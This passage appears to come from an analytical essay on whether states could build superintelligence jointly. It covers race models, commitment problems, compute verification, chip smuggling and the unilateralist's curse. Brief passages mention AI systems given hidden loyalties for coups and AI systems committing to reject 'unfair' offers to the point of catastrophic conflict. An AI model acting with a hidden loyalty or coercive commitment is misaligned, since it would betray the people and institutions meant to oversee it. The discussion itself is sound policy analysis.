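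*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never passes the point at which either would stop if its rival stood still. Each is willing to stop there because it knows the other will see it and follow. A race that continues until disaster can become self-sustaining if the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each suspects the other of being a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in ruin. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

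Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable. Faster safety research and greater patience favour restraint, but the firms may still race even when safety research is almost as fast as the fastest possible development. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

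These results qualify the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. In that model the teams choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to cut corners on safety. When teams can respond to what they see, they can also use it to reward restraint. Leaders and laggards may also be able to trade. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries, so each has a reason to keep its word.

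However, Fudenberg and Koh mainly model firms that want profits. They suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China, but in their models a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up later. A state that fears its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage does not expect to be able to catch up. If a state could win the race with one undetected sprint, the threat to resume racing afterwards would not deter it, and the states would again face something like a one-time choice.

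### Putting the models to use

Even where a model has a clear solution, people may not play it. Two experimental studies use a simple race between companies. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it develops safely or 1.5 if it develops unsafely. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends at an unknown moment, when the leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything if it has developed unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria when companies are either always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of losing everything is below about 51%, safe play is the only one above 92%, and both are stable in between. In the experiment, players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that people play such races in more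 varied ways than language models, which go to extremes. The loss in these games hurts only the winner, so the studies can't show how anyone would treat a risk to the whole world. They do suggest that a government's position in the race may influence it more than the average risk does, as in the world of Subversion.

Formal models have refuted the claim that rational states must race. They show that two selfish states would prefer a mutual pause if the shared danger were large enough or the winner's advantage small enough. The models can't establish that either condition holds in the world, because nobody has measured *W*, *C* or σ, and states' choices depend on the values a few leaders assume for these variables. A leader who thinks the risk is negligible and the prize is world dominance is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if better-informed people would see a trust game.

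The models also offer little evidence about joint projects, because the states in them can race, pause or slow down but cannot combine programmes with a rival, give up control of the work or negotiate terms. The closest equivalent is a mutual pause with a low *W*, which appeals to both sides as long as each expects to receive its share.

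## Why a promise to share would be hard to believe

A promise to share superintelligence would remove the motive to race only if each state believed it, and the second premise of the case against a joint project is that they wouldn't. Whoever controls a superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and nobody could then force them to share. The other partners can foresee this before the project starts, so even a sincere promise may not persuade them.

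### The commitment problem

A promise to share would be hard to believe because of a commitment problem, a concept from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon noted that war destroys lives and resources, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He found two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so misjudge what the other side would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they agree on who would win but still cannot settle, because one side will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can hold it to its word.

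Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The threat of retaliation sustains restraint in some models of a long race, but it doesn't here, because the first betrayal kills the person who would retaliate.

A promise can be hard to believe even when both sides understand each other's motives. Before 1914, Russia was growing stronger and might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not press too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Better relations or franker talks would not have changed that.

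A state that sends its chips and best researchers to a shared laboratory abroad hands over something the recipient could use against it. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they couldn't trust him not to use the islands to extract more concessions later, and the two countries fought the Winter War, which both had wanted to avoid.

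Powell (2006) found that Fearon's kinds of commitment problem share a basic mechanism. In the cases above, power is about to shift, and an agreement made now will not bind the side that gains power. Superintelligence could produce a larger and faster shift than in any of those cases. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems would add to the risk of a pre-emptive attack. For a joint project, the more immediate danger is that states refuse to join.

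### What guarantee would be enough

Suppose superintelligence would bring benefits worth 1 in total, and State A could secure 0.4 by acting alone now. State B offers to host a joint project and promises A 0.5. But if the project succeeds, B will be dominant and could cut A's share to 0.1. If A expects B to do so, it will refuse, because 0.1 is less than the 0.4 it could get alone. If B would also get 0.4 alone, each state ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 is lost in the race.

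Promising A a bigger share won't persuade it to join if it is sure that B will break the promise. A would join if B could never push A's share below some figure above 0.4, so a guaranteed 0.41 would attract A more than an empty promise of 0.9.

A may also think there is some chance that B will keep its word. If that chance is *q*, joining is worth 0.5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.4 only when *q* is above 75%. Other terms change the confidence that A needs:

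| Promised share | Share A keeps if B breaks the promise | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | any chance at all |

If B promises A a share of 0.9, A has every reason to think that B is lying, because keeping the promise would leave B with 0.1, which is less than B could get alone. Raising the share that A keeps after a betrayal is sounder than promising A more, because it protects A and reduces what B gains by cheating.

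Whether A joins also depends on what it expects from going alone. A state that expected only 0.05 by itself would join even if it were certain of being cheated. Doubt about the promise to share therefore matters most for strong states such as the United States and China, which a joint project needs most.

### Who could break the bargain

The other members would have the most reason to distrust the host country, because the laboratory, its machines and most of its staff would be on the host's territory, within reach of its police and army. The host would be most tempted to seize the project just before it succeeded, when the other members had already contributed nearly everything.

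The other members could defect by taking the results home, even without stealing a finished model. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguishes the practical skill needed to run a huge training job from the recipe for the AI, such as its architecture. A country with its own AI industry already has the skill, and somebody could pass on the recipe "in a one-hour call". Staff who left for a national programme could therefore take much of the project's value with them in their heads, although they would leave its computers behind.

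A small group inside the project might also seize it. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon cites work on "AI-enabled coups", in which the head of a project, a politician or an officer gives AI systems a hidden loyalty to one person. Members would then have to trust the people who train the AI as well as the government that hosts it.

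Torges is more hopeful about promises in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. The paper models two developers who can build compatible systems or build one together, and who both lose if they fail to coordinate. They may disagree over terms, but once they agree, neither gains by defecting, so the agreement needs no enforcement. This is true only while a defector still needs its partner. Torges notes that coordination is nearly assured only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that such a developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage anyway.

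### Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty

Aschenbrenner objects to arms control in general, and his objection applies to the ban on rival projects that a joint project would need. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. It barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and if AI rapidly improves itself, a few months might be enough.

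Aschenbrenner then argues that a government that took the danger of superintelligence seriously would also see how much it could gain from it, and would believe that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. It would want to break out of a treaty and would expect its rival to want the same.

Some arms-control agreements survive even when each side suspects the other of cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly rushing to build more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first state to build a few would have a military advantage over everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would have the same problem, and that the fast pace of technological change would add to the difficulty. He calls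 hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" and prefers that a coalition of democracies win a clear lead and then offer terms to other countries.

The argument holds only if breaking away from the project would be both easy and rewarding. How easy it would be depends on whether others could detect and stop it, and how rewarding it would be depends on whether a short lead can become a lasting one.

### Does a short lead last?

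Leads could grow if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, though the follower need not fall further behind in time. Suppose two countries develop along the same path, six months apart, and each one's speed depends only on how advanced its AI is. The follower then reaches every point on the path six months after the leader, however fast they both go. But as they speed up, those six months contain more progress. At twice the original speed, they contain a year's worth, and at ten times the speed, five years' worth. A short lead would become permanent only if the leader could use its temporary superiority to stop the follower.

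Recent evidence suggests that the gap could grow quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe tests of public models by the evaluation group METR. They conclude that the abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because the improvement could also come from more money and computing power.

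METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for that effect directly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautiously attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

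A doubling of research speed is dramatic, but it could happen only once. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that it will compound. For it to compound, better AI must supply more research labour, which must add to the total research effort and so produce even better AI. The findings made Davidson much more confident about how much labour AI can supply, but only slightly more confident that labour can make up for scarce computing power. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a shortage could still slow them later. This would matter for a member that quit a joint project, because it would have plenty of AI labour but few of the project's chips.

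The idea that a short lead will grow is therefore more plausible than it was in 2024. But no one has proven that the growth compounds, and faster research alone would not let the leader shut out its rivals.

### Theft and nuclear deterrents

A leader's advantage would shrink if its rival could steal its work. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of trade secrets from Google in 2024. Aschenbrenner thought that American laboratories were so poorly protected in 2024 that China could steal their key methods, or even a finished model.

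If so, breaking away is less rewarding than Aschenbrenner's case against treaties implies. He answers that a thief could use the stolen AI to start its own intelligence explosion, and might win by being less cautious. Theft would then keep the race close but not end it. A joint project would need strong security against outsiders, but the same security would also help a host that seized the project keep everyone else out.

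Nuclear weapons might limit what a state could achieve even with a secure lead in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI or superintelligence is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome that deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them in flight.

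Fearon thinks a successful disarming strike and a perfect missile shield are both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into lakes such as Baikal and Superior. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon concedes that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat these measures.

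Aschenbrenner, unlike Fearon, expects superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that better sensors could locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also rejects Fearon's confidence. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can conceive of it, and that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. Fearon's case is strong against a lead of a few months in ordinary military technology, but weaker against a superintelligence that has had years to prepare or can find methods of attack nobody has thought of.

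If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons provide part of the guarantee that State A lacked. The host of a joint project could not conquer a nuclear-armed partner or easily coerce it over its vital interests, so the partner would keep a larger share after a betrayal. But the partner could not use its weapons to force the host to hand over medicines, profits or access to the AI. Nuclear weapons would therefore reassure governments that mainly fear conquest, but not those that joined for the benefits. Members without nuclear weapons would lack this protection, though many of them have little chance of building superintelligence alone and so have less to lose by joining.

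### Could the members tie their hands?

Fearon describes one general remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength so that it cannot exploit its partner later. European powers used to do this through "compensation", so when one gained territory, others could expect gains of their own. Proposals to secure a joint project apply the same principle to computers and AI models.

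Split custody would make it harder for any member to run the finished model alone, but might not prevent it. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and divide the key so that, for example, any three of five members could unlock them together. A departing member could then take only a file it couldn't use. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so a host that seized the building while the model was running might not need the other members' parts of the key. Encryption also can't protect ideas that scientists remember.

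Shared hosting would spread the machines across several countries. If B seized its own portion and could push A's share down only to 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would need 50% confidence in B rather than 75%. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so one host's portion might be enough to run a stolen copy. Shared hosting therefore protects an unfinished project better than a finished one. Brundage discusses chips that others could switch off remotely if a state broke the rules, which would make seized machines less valuable. American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most advanced AI chips, so China would have to trust that the switch did not favour the United States.

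Staged release would divide the work into small steps, with members sharing the gains from each before starting the next. Fearon's theory gives this some support. He finds that territory can cause a war of this kind only if the smallest possible transfer would suddenly shift power by a large amount. If the parties can trade territory in small pieces, they can keep adjusting the terms. Similarly, a member that cheated at an early stage would gain little, and the others could leave.

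This works only if progress is gradual. If AI research compounds, one late stage could be worth more than all the earlier ones together, and the threat to leave afterwards would not deter anyone. Members also become less able to succeed alone the longer they stay. After five years without a national programme, State A might no longer be able to secure 0.4 alone. It could keep its laboratory ready to restart, but the ban on rival projects is meant to prevent that.

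Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could also let countries make binding commitments. A superintelligence designed to uphold the agreed division, and to refuse orders from anyone who tried to change it, would provide the enforcement that Fearon's gunslingers lacked. But every member would first have to be convinced that the system had that goal and no hidden loyalty to its makers. Developers would need to solve much of the alignment problem, and prove to suspicious governments that they had done so, before the system became too powerful to correct.

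States could use the same ability to make threats. Torges warns that AI systems might commit themselves to rejecting any offer they considered unfair, and that two systems with different ideas of fairness could enter a catastrophic conflict even if each was loyal to its owner. A single joint system would avoid that conflict, but the project's members would have to agree on how to divide the benefits before they built it. Less capable AI could help sooner by monitoring the laboratory and warning members of a breach, but it could not force a host country that seized the laboratory to give it back.

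## Whether cheating could be detected

The third premise is that a state could secretly build superintelligence after promising not to. Members of a joint project would have to watch both the shared laboratory and the world outside it.

States could verify a joint laboratory much more easily than the ban on rival projects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) sort possible agreements by how well states could verify them. They find that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, because international institutions usually tell their members enough to show that nobody is misusing what they contributed. The ban would depend on rules about what each other's data centres compute. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify such rules, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

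### What inspectors would need to see

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to track. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but even a small missing share could be enough for a dangerous project. The stock is also growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months.

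Large data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. But developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so a secret project might not need a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart's MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding hidden buildings.

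Training runs are much less visible. A rival government can spot a data centre by satellite and may learn something about its work from spies, but neither method can reliably establish what all the chips are computing. Inspectors need the operator's cooperation to find that out.

The use of finished models is even harder to observe. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. Barnett concludes that governments need to prevent the training of dangerous models, including any that could automate much of AI research. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, which suggests that such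 models may be close.

Research on better methods leaves few physical traces, but it needs people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so somebody might notice if a government recruited the best of them for a secret programme. However, a state with no secret programme would struggle to prove that it had none, especially if it kept inspectors out of its military laboratories. And if AI systems did the research, there would be fewer people to watch.

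### How the checks would work

To set up a chip registry, each member would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that they stayed there. Factories would report every new chip, and inspectors would follow it to a registered site. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Future chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Such chips would reduce the need for visits, but they would first need better protection against tampering.

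Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. This is conceivable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. In the extreme case, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, though it would lose the chips' economic benefits.

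Monitoring what the chips compute is more complicated. In one method, called compute accounting, the operator keeps a record of every job. A verifier repeats a sample of the jobs on a computer that both sides trust and checks that the results match. The operator passes if the unexplained computing time is too short for a forbidden training run.

The standard would be demanding. MIRI's draft agreement limits a run to 10²⁴ operations. If an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing power, performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of that size would take about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out one such run.

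Repeating a job could also expose commercial or military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a way round this:

1. While the data centre works, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
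4. Only the results of the tests leave the building.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the codes. Otherwise, special devices in the data centre's network could produce them. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to design and install, but they acknowledge many open questions about cost and scale. Adding new mechanisms to the chips themselves would take years, and a rival could not easily confirm that the new parts had no hidden purpose.

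Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder option that would not require anyone to see the operator's code. Inspectors would limit how much data could pass between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model efficiently across the groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

Intelligence agencies would check whether the declarations were complete. They can compare a state's list of data centres with satellite images, electricity supplies and trade records. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could uncover things sensors would miss, such as a project's purpose, and states could set them up fairly quickly. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on these two methods alone, because people can be unreliable and interviews can expose secrets.

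| Check | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declarations, counting and cameras | Tamper-resistant chips that report their location |
| Inspections | Site visits, if governments allow them | Ways to inspect sensitive sites without exposing secrets |
| Workload monitoring | Switching chips off; limited use of existing security features | Neutral data centres, network devices and tools that can withstand attack by a state |
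| Intelligence | Satellites, power analysis and trade records | Better knowledge of where existing chips are |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Methods from other fields | Legal protection and secure channels for AI staff |

In 2024, most of the technical methods in Scher and Thiergart's report were years from use. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that chip-monitoring mechanisms still needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Harack and colleagues' five-year forecast assumes a serious effort that governments have yet to make.

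### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 shows what a complete system might look like. Scher and colleagues designed it for a moratorium, but they list a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs are unrestricted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ban would start at a hundredth of that amount. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was trained with about four times the permitted FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

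Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about a week to pass 10²². The cap would make a large secret run slow on any single cluster, but it would not prevent smaller runs that require approval.

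The draft's ban on research also covers work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, and would treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research.

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other, so neither would have to rely on an international inspectorate it did not trust. Both would also have to watch every other country capable of hosting a project.

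Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its lead. Governments could also use the controls on chips and researchers for repression, although Scher and colleagues think superintelligence itself poses a greater risk of repression. A state might also break the agreement openly. Because the draft agreement allows chips to remain in use, such a state might need little time to build superintelligence. If members dismantled the chips and factories instead, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

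### When a fixed limit stops working

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and this is the hardest problem for any limit on it. A developer could therefore obey the limit, or train in secret on a few chips, and still build a model the limit was meant to prevent.

Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Suppose that a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows how long it would take before an equally capable model fell within each of the draft's limits, if the limits never changed.

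| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

At Ho's central rate, developers could legally train a model as good as today's largest after two years, and could do so without approval after four. Scher and colleagues used a rate of 3 in their draft, which roughly doubles those times. By contrast, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate above the top of Ho's interval.

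Governments could keep lowering the limits, but the checks would become more intrusive. At a tenfold yearly rate, a cap of 16 chips would have to fall to 1.6 after a year and 0.16 after two to remain equally strict. Inspectors would then have to monitor gaming computers, since the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as powerful as specialised AI chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft restricts research as well as hardware, even though research is much harder to observe.

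Progress in training methods might slow once large training runs stopped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements help large models much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold efficiency gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. If models stopped getting larger, developers would no longer gain efficiency by applying these methods at greater scale. Ho cautions that the study extrapolates from small experiments to models at least 100,000 times larger, and thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, some of which other models generate. A ban on large runs would cut off the supply of stronger models to learn from, but not stop people improving data in other ways.

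The table may therefore be too pessimistic about a world that enforces the ban, but it is too optimistic if AI systems speed up the research or if somebody discovers a completely new approach that needs far less computing power. Inspectors might get no warning in either case, because the chips would still be at their registered locations.

### What export controls show about tracking chips

US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022, give some evidence of how well a government can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the central estimate, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four months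 if they worked together efficiently.

The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and news reports describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that companies or individuals allegedly diverted or could not account for. Epoch AI assumes this is probably about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. It compares the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, used similar reasoning to estimate that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024.

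On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling he had long denied. He said Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

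The senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while an Nvidia inventory of its sites found about 86,000. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia teams visited data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing chips may have an innocent explanation.

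The case shows that an inspection proves little if the owner can refuse part of it. A treaty would need to treat such a refusal as a possible breach and specify what would follow. Cheaters may also not need to move chips across a border. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers had remotely used advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A registry would miss this if it recorded where chips were but not who was using them.

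Trade records can reveal diverted chips without a site visit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But analysts published this discrepancy in September 2026, long after most of the trade.

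Chip smuggling is harder to stop under export controls than it would be under a treaty, because the United States imposed the controls on a rival that wanted the chips, and selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. Under a joint project, the Chinese government would have agreed to register its chips and would have reason to stop smugglers. But it would first have to find the chips that had already arrived, and the United States would have to believe the total. This would have been much easier if a registry had started in 2022.

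### How much certainty is enough

States don't need to detect every breach. They need a good enough chance of detecting a serious one in time to respond, and that chance must be high enough to discourage anyone from trying. The moratorium example based on Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the numbers. There, keeping the agreement was worth 0.5 to each of two equally strong states, and a secret violator was sure to win, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that timely discovery leads to an open race on equal terms. The chance of discovery needed to make cheating unattractive then depends on *C*, the cost of losing control:

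| *C* | Value of cheating if nobody notices | Value of cheating if others discover it | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.275 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.125 | 12% |

Governments that fear superintelligence can therefore accept fairly poor detection, while governments that think it safe need detection to be much closer to certain. Harsh penalties would lower the chance of detection they require, and a head start for the cheat would raise it.

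Several mediocre checks may together make detection likely enough. A secret project needs chips, a site, electricity and skilled staff. If investigators had a 25% chance of noticing each, and the chances were independent, they would have a 68% chance of noticing at least one. That would deter a government with a *C* of 1, but not one with a *C* of 0. In practice the chances are not independent, because a state that is good at keeping one secret is often good at keeping others. The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme after signing a ban.

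Inspectors must also discover a secret project early. If they have a 20% chance of noticing it each month, they have a 93% chance of catching a project that takes a year, but only a 49% chance of catching one that takes three months. Better methods and faster chips shorten the project, and a stolen or hidden model could shorten it further. Inspectors could compensate by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then accuse innocent states more often, and a false accusation could itself wreck the agreement.

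A joint project could tolerate later detection of cheating than a moratorium could. Its laboratory would continue to make progress, perhaps with most of the world's chips and leading researchers, so anyone cheating would have to overtake it in secret with far fewer of both. This advantage would be smaller if the laboratory had paused because it could not make its next system safe, since a less careful rival could use that time to catch up.

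## How many parties would have to agree

The fourth premise is that too many parties would have to agree, because any capable state or company that stayed outside a joint project could build superintelligence. Even if inspectors found a holdout, somebody would have to stop it. How serious this problem is depends on how many parties are capable, how likely each is to go ahead, and how much pressure the project's members could put on them.

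### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the whole world gets cooler. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely that member is to have overestimated the benefits. The group will therefore act too often, even if every member wants only what is best for all.

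In one model, nobody knows an initiative's true value. Each of *n* parties makes its own estimate, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful, each party has a probability *p* of going ahead by mistake. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1, that chance is 41% for five parties and 88% for twenty. To keep the chance to 10%, *p* would have to be about 0.02 for five parties and 0.005 for twenty.

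The same formula applies if some parties go ahead for selfish reasons, which make *p* larger. Fear of a rival can also raise it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that this started the British atomic project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

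The parties would also have to hold back for as long as the project lasted. If each of twenty parties had a 1% chance of breaking away each year, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 87%.

A similar problem arises if a treaty takes effect only when everyone has ratified it. If each of twenty countries has a 10% chance of refusing, the treaty has only a 12% chance of taking effect. Negotiators can avoid this by letting the treaty start with fewer members, but that doesn't stop a country outside the treaty from building superintelligence.

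### When parties influence one another

The formula assumes that each party decides independently, but governments see the same accidents, read the same research and watch what others do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every party comes to see the danger as serious. If that happens, each party has a 2% chance of going ahead, and if it doesn't, 18%. Each party's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one holdout among twenty parties falls from 88% to 66%.

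A large coalition could reduce the risk much further by offering benefits to those who join and denying chips to those who don't. The table shows the chance that at least one party goes ahead if each has a 10% chance of wanting to.

| Assumption | Five parties | Twenty parties |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, no pressure | 41% | 88% |
| Shared view of the danger, no pressure | 36% | 66% |
| Independent choices, coalition stops half of those who want to go ahead | 23% | 64% |
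| Independent choices, coalition stops nine in ten | 5% | 18% |
| As above, but nobody can stop the coalition's two leaders | 21% | 32% |

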